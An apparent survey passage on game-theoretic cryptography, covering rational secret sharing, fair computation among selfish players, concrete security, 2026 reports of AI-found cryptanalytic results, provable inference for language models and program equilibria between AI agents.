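The main ideas date from 2004 to 2010, and later work has mostly extended them to new settings. *Cryptographic Rational Secret Sharing Schemes over General Networks* considers networks in which some players are not directly connected, and finds that a protocol may resist some groups larger than its nominal limit, depending on their positions in the network. *Game Theory-Based Rational Secret Sharing Scheme with Quantum Resistant* (Song, Chi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games* (2025) treats Halpern and Teague's work as a precursor for a different task, in which self-interested computers in a network choose a set of members with no two directly connected.

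Psomas and colleagues cite rational secret sharing as a case where protocols work under an explicit assumption about what the players want. This is a different kind of assumption from an honest majority. Someone who can estimate the payoffs can check it by using Gordon and Katz's bound to calculate whether a player gains by withholding a share.

Other researchers study the reverse problem, in which the holders recover a secret they were supposed to keep divided. This matters, for example, when several servers hold shares of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) construct schemes that make it possible to trace leaked shares to their holders. One of their constructions needs only one-way functions.

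## Rational multiparty computation

In most secure computation protocols, as Dodis and Rabin describe them, the players split their private inputs into shares, compute on the shares, and finally reveal their shares of the result. Selfish players may refuse to reveal their shares, so Halpern and Teague use a rational secret sharing protocol to recover the result. Unlike in secret sharing, the players have private inputs, which they can lie about and which help them guess the result.

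### Honest, malicious and selfish players

A protocol can be cryptographically secure and still fail among selfish players. Suppose any two of three players can recover a secret by announcing signed shares. One malicious player who stays silent can't stop the two honest ones from recovering it. But if all three are selfish, perhaps nobody will announce a share, because doing so is weakly dominated by staying silent. Conversely, Gordon and Katz's protocol with fake rounds works among selfish players, but a malicious player who doesn't mind losing the secret can end it for everybody by withholding a share in a fake round.

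The gap narrows if the protocol only has to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating while everyone else honestly follows the protocol. Katz observes that a completely fair protocol secure against t malicious players is therefore also an equilibrium against groups of t selfish players, provided those players would have cooperated with a trusted party. He conjectures that the converse holds for protocols that work for all payoffs. Modeling players as selfish becomes interesting when complete fairness is impossible, or when one wants more than a Nash equilibrium.

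### Lying to the trusted party

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each hold a bit. Each wants most of all to learn whether the number of 1s is odd and, after that, prefers that the others not learn it. They give their bits to a trusted party, who announces the result. If Ann reports the opposite of her bit, the announcement is always wrong. She reverses it to get the right answer, while Bob and Carol believe the wrong one.

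A secure protocol only imitates the trusted party, so it can't prevent this. The players can't settle on lying either. If all three reverse their bits and then reverse the announced result, they all get the right answer, but Ann could do better by telling the truth. The other two lies would cancel out, so the announced result would already be right, and Bob and Carol would wrongly reverse it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked which functions selfish players would compute truthfully. A function is non-cooperatively computable if reporting one's true input to a trusted party, and believing the reply, is an equilibrium. Dodis and Rabin describe two ways to fail:

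- **Dominated functions.** Some player has an input that settles the result alone. That player already knows the answer and has no reason to help the others.
- **Reversible functions.** Some player can report a false input that sometimes changes the announcement, and can always work out the true result from the false one.

If players would never risk losing the right answer to keep it from others, these are the only two ways.

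| Function | Does truth-telling hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | No | A liar reverses the announcement |
| Total of three salaries | No | A liar who adds 10,000 subtracts it again |
| Did everyone vote yes? | No | A player who votes no knows the answer |
| Majority of three votes | Yes | A liar can lose the answer |

In the majority vote, suppose Ann favors yes but reports no. If the announced result is no, she can't tell whether the other two disagreed, which would make the true result yes, or both voted no, which would make it no.

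The total of the salaries fails even though the protocol for computing it hides each salary perfectly. The same problem affects a commercial use suggested by Abraham, Dolev and colleagues in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, where rival companies compute medians or averages over their combined databases. A company that knows how many records went into an average can mislead its rivals by falsifying its own figures, then work out the true average for itself.

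Players may also want to protect their own inputs and discover those of others. McGrew, Porter and Shoham add these two motives to the wish to know the answer and to keep it from others. For functions with a yes-or-no result, the 24 possible rankings of the four motives reduce to four cases.

Katz thinks it is a mistake to consider only functions that players compute truthfully. He would start from any equilibrium the players have with the trusted party, including one in which they lie, and require the protocol to preserve it and its payoffs. The protocol can then be judged separately from whether these players should be computing the function together. This doesn't solve the problem in the odd-or-even example, where one equilibrium is for everyone to report a random bit, and nobody learns anything from a protocol that preserves it.

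### Stopping before the other player learns the result

Cleve's 1986 theorem on coin tossing implies that two parties can't, in general, compute a function with complete fairness, which would guarantee that a cheating party learns the result only if the other party does too. Some functions can be computed with complete fairness, but cryptographers know relatively few of them.

In *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, Asharov, Canetti and Hazay found that assuming selfish players doesn't always help. In a typical case, Ann and Bob each hold a random bit and want to know whether the bits differ. A player gets 1 for being the only one who is right, −1 for being the only one who is wrong, and 0 otherwise. No protocol that gives both players the right answer noticeably more than half the time is an equilibrium.

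Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, noticed that these players have no reason to compute anything. With a trusted party, both are right and get 0. If both guess, each is the only one right a quarter of the time and the only one wrong a quarter of the time, so each also gets 0 on average. If being right together is instead worth ½ to each, using the trusted party gives ½, while refusing and guessing gives only ⅛ on average.

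Groce and Katz prove that if every player does strictly worse by refusing the trusted party, then there is a protocol that computes the function correctly, except with negligible probability, and following it is a computational Nash equilibrium. The protocol hides when the players learn the result, as in rational secret sharing.

1. A secure computation secretly picks a real round. Each round is the real one with probability p if no earlier round was.
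2. It prepares a value for each player in each round. From the real round on, this is the true result. Before that, it is a guess of the sort the player would make knowing only their own input. It splits every value into two pieces and gives one piece to each player.
3. In each round, Bob sends the missing piece of Ann's value, and then Ann sends the missing piece of Bob's.
4. If one player stops, the other uses the last value received.

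Bob gains nothing by stopping, because Ann always gets her value first. If Ann stops before the real round, Bob is left with a guess, just as if she had refused the trusted party, so she expects ⅛. If she stops in the real round, she gets at most 1. If she stops later, Bob already has the answer. With random bits, a guess looks the same to her as the true result, so following the protocol is best if

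½ > p + ⅛(1 − p), or equivalently p < 3/7.

With p = 0.4 and 40 rounds, the chance that the real round never comes is about one in a billion.

The guesses have to come from the right distribution, because if Bob's early values were worse than his own guesses, Ann could profit by stopping early and leaving him with one of those values.

The theorem also covers players who send false messages or change their inputs. The secure computation attaches a tag to each piece so that any alteration is detected. Changing an input doesn't benefit a player if it wouldn't have done so with the trusted party. The designer must still know the payoffs and how likely each input is, and a protocol that is fair for one set of payoffs may not be fair for another. Groce and Katz leave stronger kinds of equilibrium to later work. Slides by Prakash (2023), also titled *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, present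 conditions by Beimel, Groce, Katz and Orlov for multiparty computation.

### Coalitions and unpredictable players

Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player deviating alone. Suppose ten people each say yes or no. If all say yes, each gets a dollar. If exactly two say no, those two get two dollars each and the others get nothing. In every other case nobody gets anything. Everyone saying yes is a Nash equilibrium, but two friends can each gain a dollar by both saying no, and if one confused person says no, everybody loses a dollar.

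Abraham and colleagues define a property for each danger. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can benefit even one of its members by deviating. This covers coalitions in which one person controls or threatens the rest. A set of strategies is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. These players may be hostile, or they may have faulty computers or unusual tastes, like the people who share files on the Gnutella network with no apparent benefit to themselves. One study found that the top 1 percent of Gnutella's hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

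A set of strategies σ is (k,t)-robust if, for every coalition C of up to k players, every separate group T of up to t players, every way φ that C might deviate, every behavior τ of T, and every member i of C,

uᵢ(τ_T, σ elsewhere) ≥ uᵢ(φ_C, τ_T, σ elsewhere).

So the coalition can't gain, even if it knows what the unpredictable players will do. The inequality doesn't include the payoffs of players outside both groups, but Abraham and colleagues note that in their protocols the t players can't affect anyone else's payoff.

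They prove that, under each of the following conditions, n players can compute any function that they would compute with a trusted party. The second column gives the largest coalition allowed among 13 players when one of them is unpredictable.

| Condition | Largest k for n = 13, t = 1 | Cryptography needed? | What the designer needs the payoffs for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(t + k) < n | 3 | No | Nothing |
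| 3t + 2k < n | 4 | No | Making false shares easy enough to detect |
| 2(t + k) < n | 5 | Yes | Choosing the key length |
| 2t + k < n | 10 | Yes | Choosing how often a round is real |

The condition 3(t + k) < n comes from counting shares. Recovering the result must require more than t + k shares, because the unpredictable players might give theirs to the coalition. The remaining players must also be able to recover it if all t + k of these players announce false shares, and correcting each false share requires two shares beyond the minimum needed for recovery.

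When 2t + k < n, the coalition may be large enough to block recovery. The players must then use random real and fake rounds, so the running time depends on the payoffs. If there are no unpredictable players, the condition 2t + k < n allows all but one player to collude.

Conventional secure computation already guarantees every player a result when fewer than half are malicious, and the first three conditions all fall within that limit. Under these conditions, Abraham and colleagues add a reason for selfish players to reveal their shares at the end. Only 2t + k < n allows half or more of the players to cheat, and even then fewer than half may be unpredictable and the other cheats must be selfish.

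The same four conditions allow players to replace a mediator in a game where everyone moves once, at the same time. When 3t + 2k < n or 2t + k < n, the players also need a punishment that leaves every coalition member worse off, even if only t + 1 players carry it out. Abraham and colleagues conjectured that none of the four conditions can be relaxed.

### Selfish players facing an adversary

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, in *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, also assume that nobody is honest. One adversary controls some players, and the rest are selfish. With ten players, their protocol splits a value into ten shares, any five of which recover it. Half the time the value is the result, and otherwise it is a fake, 0, which the result can never be. Each player broadcasts a share with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. If a share is missing and the value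 is fake, everyone stops for good.

The protocol tolerates three adversarial players out of ten, or ⌈n/2⌉ − 2 in general. If a selfish player withholds a share, the other six still have enough shares to learn the result. The payoff for learning the result alone therefore doesn't matter, as in Asharov and Lindell's example with a spare share.

Four adversarial players would be too many, because they could give their shares to two of the six selfish players. Each of those two could then add their own share, learn the result and leave, and the other four selfish players would be one share short.

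Covert offers of this kind also restrict which functions the players can compute. In a majority vote among five, two adversarial players who voted the same way as Ann could show her their votes, and she would then know the result and have no reason to take part. Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos therefore require that t + 1 inputs never be enough to compute the function.

For a single selfish deviator, the limit is the same as Abraham and colleagues' 2(t + k) < n, but the guarantee is weaker because the adversary can still make everyone stop without an output by withholding a share in a fake round.

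Groce, Katz and colleagues, in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, consider an adversary who is itself selfish. In Byzantine agreement, a group must settle on one value although some members may be traitors. Classical theorems rule this out when half or more are traitors, but under some natural assumptions about what the adversary wants, agreement is possible even then.

### Security properties as equilibria

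Asharov and colleagues also work in the other direction, translating cryptographic definitions into games. Two players run a protocol, and each may continue or stop before sending a message. The payoffs are chosen so that continuing to the end is a computational Nash equilibrium in every game of a family exactly when the protocol has a given security property. The payoffs aren't meant to describe what real people want.

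| Property | Inputs | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One of two values for Ann, both giving the same result | −1 if Bob guesses which one she has, otherwise 0 |
| Correctness | Any fixed pair | 1 if her output is right or she never starts, otherwise 0 |
| Fairness | One of two values for each player | 1 if only she is right, −1 if only Bob is, otherwise 0 |

To capture privacy, the game lets Ann refuse to start, in which case Bob guesses right half the time and she loses ½ on average. If the protocol leaked anything useful, Bob would guess right more often and Ann would prefer not to start. The leak must lower Ann's payoff, because rewarding Bob for it would give her no reason to prevent it.

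The translation is exact for privacy (given a correct protocol) and for correctness, but the fairness game is equivalent to gradual release, which is weaker than the usual fairness property. Gradual release requires that no single round raise a player's chance of predicting the result by more than a negligible amount. Correctness noticeably above one half is therefore impossible, because each player starts with an even chance between two possible results, and polynomially many negligible increases add up to a negligible increase.

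Asharov and colleagues construct fair protocols with correctness of one half or less. In one of them, both players get the right result half the time and both get the wrong one otherwise. Each output alone is no better than a coin toss, so the players learn only that they are both right or both wrong.

The translation covers two players who may stop early but otherwise follow the protocol. Halpern and Pass's theorem on costly computation covers more players and arbitrary cheating, but it restates security as a whole, using a very large class of games, and doesn't show which payoffs correspond to which property. Asharov and colleagues leave open how to extend their property-by-property approach to players who send false messages, though they expect that Nash equilibrium will no longer be enough. In their games, a player who stops ends the game, so nobody can make an empty threat. A player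 who receives a false message can still respond, so the definition would have to specify which responses are credible.

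## Hardness assumptions against a more capable counterparty

Most protocols that let selfish players replace a mediator, recover a secret or compute together assume that no player can break the cryptography. The theorems formalize this assumption by limiting every player to polynomial time. But Ann's opponent might be an intelligence agency, a company with an unpublished algorithm, or an AI system that is better at mathematics than any human researcher. Such an opponent might be able to read her messages while staying within polynomial time.

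### Guarantees for a particular key

The definitions of hiding, binding and computational equilibrium are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the key length n grows. For every efficient attack there is some n beyond which the attack almost always fails, but the definitions don't specify that n. A scheme could therefore count as secure even if an attack broke it within a second at every key length now in use.

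Computer scientists have long struggled to define "efficient". Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* that in 1965 Jack Edmonds wanted to call his method for pairing up the points of a graph efficient but had no language for the claim. Polynomial time later became the standard meaning, although it describes how the work grows with the size of the problem and doesn't specify the total amount.

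Concrete security measures an attacker's running time and success with numbers instead of growth rates. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure at a given key length if no attacker who runs for at most t steps does better than chance by more than ε. Cryptographers say that a scheme has 128 bits of security if breaking it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker who does less work has a proportionally smaller chance of success. Nobody can prove such a figure for the schemes in everyday use, so cryptographers estimate it from the best published attack.

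The estimate also has to allow for losses in the proofs. If Ann encrypts a million messages, the standard proof multiplies the bound on an attacker's advantage by a million, or about 2²⁰, so a scheme with 128 bits of security for one message is guaranteed only about 108 bits for all of them.

An equilibrium stated this way holds only for a given computing budget. Suppose the payoffs in a game differ by at most $5, and Bob can spend 2⁸⁰ steps attacking a scheme with 128 bits of security. His chance of success is about 2⁻⁴⁸, so cheating gains him at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ dollars. If he can spend 2¹²⁸ steps, the limit on his gain rises to about the full $5, and the guarantee no longer deters him from cheating.

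Either kind of guarantee can fail while the other holds. OpenAI's algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis tests whether formulas are satisfiable, and for large enough formulas it is faster than trying every assignment. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result also gives nothing new for problems that need many extra variables when rewritten as formulas. Attacking a cipher is usually such a problem, since a formula that describes a 128-bit cipher has thousands of variables.

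HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, is the opposite case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on it in July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the middle version and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the largest. The attack still takes exponential time, so little has changed asymptotically. But at a billion steps a second, breaking the smallest version would now take about five minutes instead of 585 years. The two larger versions remain out of reach, and the attack affected no production system.

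### More computers, better algorithms, quantum computers

A billion is about 2³⁰, so an opponent with a billion times more computing power reduces security by about 30 bits. At a billion billion tries a second, going through all 128-bit keys takes about 11 trillion years, while an opponent a billion times faster needs about 11,000 years. The defender can cancel this advantage by adding 30 bits to a symmetric key, which takes very little extra computation. RSA keys have to grow much more, since going from 896 to 2,048 bits adds only about 35 bits of security.

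A better algorithm can do far more damage. Suppose the best known attack on a scheme takes 2ⁿ steps, and someone finds one that takes n^(log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2. At n = 512, the number of steps falls from 2⁵¹² to 512⁹, or 2⁸¹, which the machine in the last example could finish in four weeks. Yet n^(log n) eventually outgrows every polynomial, so this attack doesn't violate the asymptotic definition, and every theorem about polynomially bounded players still applies to the scheme.

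Quantum computers change which strategies count as efficient. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so a player with a large enough one could break RSA without exceeding a polynomial limit. The definition of a polynomially bounded agent excludes this player only because it refers to ordinary computers with access to random bits. Quantum computers help less against a cipher with no structure to exploit. The best quantum search takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, so doubling the key length offsets the speedup.

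The table starts from a scheme that takes 2ⁿ steps to break.

| Opponent's advantage | Work at n = 512 | Key length needed for 128 bits of security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2⁵¹² | 128 |
| A billion times more computing | Equivalent to 2⁴⁸² | 158 |
| Quantum search | 2²⁵⁶ | 256 |
| An algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps | 2⁸¹ | About 2,500 |
| An algorithm that takes n³ steps | 2²⁷ | About 7 trillion |

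Longer keys are a practical answer to everything except the polynomial algorithm in the last row.

### The findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, containing results found by an internal version of Claude. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding grid points close to a given position. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signing messages, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack on these structured lattices and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

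The attack takes about n^(log n) steps when the number of structured blocks is fixed and their size n grows. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that it doesn't threaten the standards at present. Even against the smallest standard keys, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. The standards fix n at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks, and the number of blocks appears in the exponent of the attack's running time. At n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, but a factor of 16 in the exponent would make it 2¹⁰²⁴.

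CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence for their security.

On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this statement appears to concern only the published lattice work. AI companies had privately told the government about other discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December three US agencies said these discoveries affect "some cryptographic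 systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December adds that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the affected schemes. They now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the government's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably weaker than people thought. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this.

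Theorems that assume only that some one-way function or oblivious transfer protocol exists still hold if a particular scheme is broken, because players can switch to another. Protocols built on factoring, such as Blum's coin toss and the selection protocol for Chicken, would need new versions if someone found a fast way to factor.

A security proof gives less protection against such discoveries than it may seem to, because it only transfers the risk to an assumption. In 2012, Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a close relative of the problem behind ML-KEM. Their proof assumes that certain problems on "ideal" lattices are hard. A June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog argues that no expert today would recommend relying on ideal lattices.

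### Whether one-way functions exist

According to *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026), it was not known in August whether one-way functions exist. A proof that they do would also settle P versus NP, which Fortnow called the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm. One reader replied that people might once have said the same about ruling out every way of packing spheres, and that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months.

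Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for cryptography based on hard problems, and refers to five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995.

| World | What is true there | What efficient players can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | No commitments by message |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but random instances are easy | No commitments by message |
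| Pessiland | Random instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | No commitments by message |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs, coin tosses by telephone |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | With oblivious transfer, any secure computation |

Proving P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Minicrypt, Ann and Bob could replace a mediator who tosses a public coin, but not one who gives them the best private advice in Chicken, because replacing that one requires oblivious transfer.

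*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that links one-way functions to the problem of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a certain polynomial number of steps. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of random strings of length n, for some polynomial p. Pseudorandom generators illustrate the connection. A string from a good generator has a short program, which contains the seed, but to an efficient observer it looks like a string that has no short program.

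A proof that P equals NP might still leave today's keys safe because, as Fortnow notes, the algorithm could be too slow for anyone to use. One-way functions would then not exist in the asymptotic sense, and computational equilibrium would lose the assumption it depends on, but breaking a 128-bit key could take more computation than anyone could perform.

### When players doubt each other's limits

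All the computational equilibria in the earlier protocols assume that each player believes the others are computationally bounded. If Ann suspects that Bob can read her messages, following the protocol may no longer be her best choice, even if he can't. So Bob has to consider what she suspects.

The following calculation, which is not from the literature, uses the game of Chicken to show how much suspicion the players can tolerate. The mediator recommends (C, C), (C, D) or (D, C) with equal probability, and each player gets 10/3 on average. Suppose a cryptographic protocol replaces the mediator, and Bob can read Ann's recommendation with probability q.

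Reading Ann's recommendation helps Bob only when the recommendation is (C, C), because in the other two cases his recommended move is already his best reply to hers. In the (C, C) case he dares, which gives him 5 instead of 4 and Ann 1 instead of 4. This case comes up a third of the time, so Ann loses 3 with probability q/3, and her average payoff falls to 10/3 − q. Bob's rises to 10/3 + q/3.

| q | Ann's average | Bob's average |
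|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 3.23 | 3.37 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

If a public coin toss decides who dares, each player's expected payoff is 3 and Bob has no secret to read. Ann therefore does better with the coin toss when q exceeds 1/3.

She can't protect herself by disobeying. If she receives C, Bob may have read it, which makes him more likely to dare and gives her more reason to be cautious. If she receives D, he will be cautious whether or not he has read it. Obeying is still an equilibrium strategy for her at every q, so only a different protocol would protect her.

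If each player can independently read the other's recommendation with probability q, both may dare and get nothing. Each player's average payoff is then 10/3 − 2q(1 + q)/3, which is lower than the coin's once q exceeds about 0.37.

In these formulas, q is the probability Ann assigns. If she puts it at one half and Bob can't read anything, she will insist on the coin, and both will lose a third of a dollar on average. Bob can't prove that he is harmless, because a proof of knowledge only shows that someone can compute something, and there is no comparable proof of inability. An unclaimed prize for factoring a number is weak evidence that nobody can factor it, because people who could might earn more by keeping quiet.

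News can therefore change how people should play without changing what anyone can compute. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret, so their statement gave Bob no new abilities. But anyone using a scheme that might be affected now has a reason to raise q. False reports can have the same effect. Martin describes two weeks of rumors before the lattice papers appeared, including false claims that RSA had been broken.

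Doubt about a hardness assumption also weakens punishments. In the repeated game where Ann and Bob punish Carol with a shared secret coin toss, she loses half the time. If they toss separate coins, she loses a quarter of the time. If Carol can read the shared toss with probability q, she loses (1 − q)/2 of the time, so separate coins punish her more when q is above one half.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the opponent's limits

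A commitment scheme can be secure against a sender or a receiver with unlimited computing power, but not both. If only Bob might have unusual computing power, Ann should use perfectly hiding commitments and Bob should use perfectly binding ones. Security then depends only on Ann's computational limits.

The same idea works in the selection protocol for Chicken. Only the player without the primes could read the other's move by factoring, so Bob should hold the primes. His proofs must also be sound against provers with unlimited power, as the graph protocol is. With these roles, q is zero for Ann. If both players might be strong, this arrangement fails, but they can use a public event that neither controls, such as a lottery draw. That costs each of them the third of a dollar that private advice would have added.

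Time is another reason to prefer perfect hiding. Binding matters only while someone can still dispute the result, but a secret may matter for decades. Valsorda quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Replacing a scheme can't protect messages already recorded. But the known ways to get nearly perfect hiding from one-way functions alone take many rounds of messages, while nearly perfect binding takes only two messages. Stronger assumptions make hiding schemes short too, but then binding depends on those assumptions.

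With enough honest participants, people can compute together without any hardness assumption. The salary protocol hides each salary from any one colleague, however much computing power that colleague has, and Bárány's result lets Ann and Bob replace their mediator with the help of two other people. Ann then has to judge whether the helpers are loyal, rather than whether Bob can break the cryptography. If a helper sides with Bob and reveals her move to him with probability r, her average payoff is 10/3 − r, so she should prefer the public coin unless she is at least two-thirds sure that this won't happen.

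Larger groups can do without cryptography, but they can then resist only smaller coalitions. Under the conditions of Abraham and colleagues, a group with cryptography and a suitable punishment can resist a coalition of more than half the players. Without cryptography, the coalition has to be smaller than half.

These protocols also need private lines between the participants. If the participants create the lines with public-key encryption, they again rely on a hardness assumption. A one-time pad avoids this, but the key must be as long as all the messages combined, and the participants must deliver it in advance. A drive holding a terabyte of random data, handed over in person, is enough to encrypt about four years of speech at telephone quality.

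Most people will keep using computational schemes and need a plan for replacing them. CIRG recommends designing systems so that users can quickly swap one scheme for another, and standardizing more kinds of scheme "even at some cost in efficiency". It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two schemes each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, there would be a 1 percent chance that both fail. The failures may not be independent if the same AI system is looking for attacks on both.

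Hybrids are already common. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older scheme. Adding ML-KEM makes messages larger, since a public key for its middle version takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a typical elliptic-curve key. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down during the update.

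Selfish players have to agree on the rules for switching schemes before they start. If either player could abandon a scheme at any time by announcing that it was broken, Ann could do so whenever she received C in Chicken, and ask for a new draw. A switch should therefore apply only from the next game.

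## Cryptographic coordination between AI agents

Ann and Bob may leave their bargaining to AI agents, which are programs built on language models. Unlike a person, an agent consists of files, so someone with access to them can check which program it is, copy it, or restart it from an earlier point. This can make an agent easier to trust than a person, but it also breaks some protocols that are safe between people.

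### Proving which model answered

People who query a model can't check which model replied, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out. A service that routes requests might have substituted a cheaper one. To let users check, the provider can publish a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and attach to each reply a proof of inference, which shows that the committed model produced it.

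*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, W the committed weights, x the prompt, and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. F has to be an exact function, but models normally run on rounded arithmetic whose results vary slightly with the software and the number of requests processed together. One changed token (a word or part of a word) can change all the later ones. Sable therefore proves claims about an integer version of the model, which picks the same most likely next token as the original at about 86 percent of positions.

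Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor for 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights, or about 0.02 seconds per token, and the whole proof costs 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

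Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reduces the work by checking a random sample of the computation.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What one proof checks** | By default, one token | A whole reply | A sample of the work behind a reply |
| **Proving time, compared with running the model** | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times | About 100 times, for a small model |
| **Proof size** | 18.8 MB | 135 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
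| **Hides the weights** | Yes | No | Yes |

Sable's proofs are not zero knowledge. Each one reveals a few values from the computation, and after about 20,000 proofs someone could work out the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

With Song's default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the work and still pass. If at least half the work is bad, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The default settings use this many checks because a provider could keep generating proofs until the checks missed the bad work. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's total chance of success would be only about 2⁻⁴¹.

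Song suggests proving only about 1 percent of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. This deters a selfish provider from cheating if the fine is more than 100 times what cheating saves on each reply.

Attested hardware has much less overhead. In a trusted execution environment, a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of which program it is running, and it shields the program's memory from the machine's owner. Song cites a slowdown of 2.9 percent for a processor that serves 64 requests at once and 15.4 percent for one that serves a single request. Users must trust the chip maker's keys and software and assume that nobody can infer secrets from the chip's timing or power use.

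Neither method shows what an agent will do next. If Ann's agent writes "I will be cautious" and proves that the committed model wrote it, Ann can still run another model, give the same model a new prompt, or make the daring move herself. She could also prove how the model would reply to a particular message from Bob, but this matters only if the model's reply decides her move. To ensure that it does, the rules of the game would have to accept only proven outputs of the committed model, just as the rules of matching pennies accept only the opened value.

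### Programs that depend on each other

If the rules do bind players to their programs, the programs can respond to one another. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated game, each gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most −3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though nobody can punish later.

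A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against one that differs by a single space. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that runs the other player's program and copies its move. Two such programs would run each other forever, so each cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other. If ε is 1 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and a program that always defects earns about −2.9 against it.

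*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. In its example, two countries, Ann and Bob, dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Bob's army wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so he would accept an offer of 0.7 or 0.3 respectively. Ann thinks there is a one in four chance that Bob's army is strong.

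If Ann offers Bob 0.7, she keeps 0.3. If she offers 0.3, she keeps 0.7 when Bob is weak and gets 0.1 from a war when he is strong, which averages 0.55. She therefore offers 0.3, and a strong Bob fights. He could prove his strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point that Ann could attack. Since the better offer she would then make would be worth no more to him than the war, he refuses to admit them.

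A conditional device solves this. Bob's device admits the inspectors only if Ann's device commits to giving him 0.75 if he is strong and 0.3 if he is weak, and to not attacking the weak point. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and fights. With these devices, a strong Bob gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and Ann's average rises to about 0.59.

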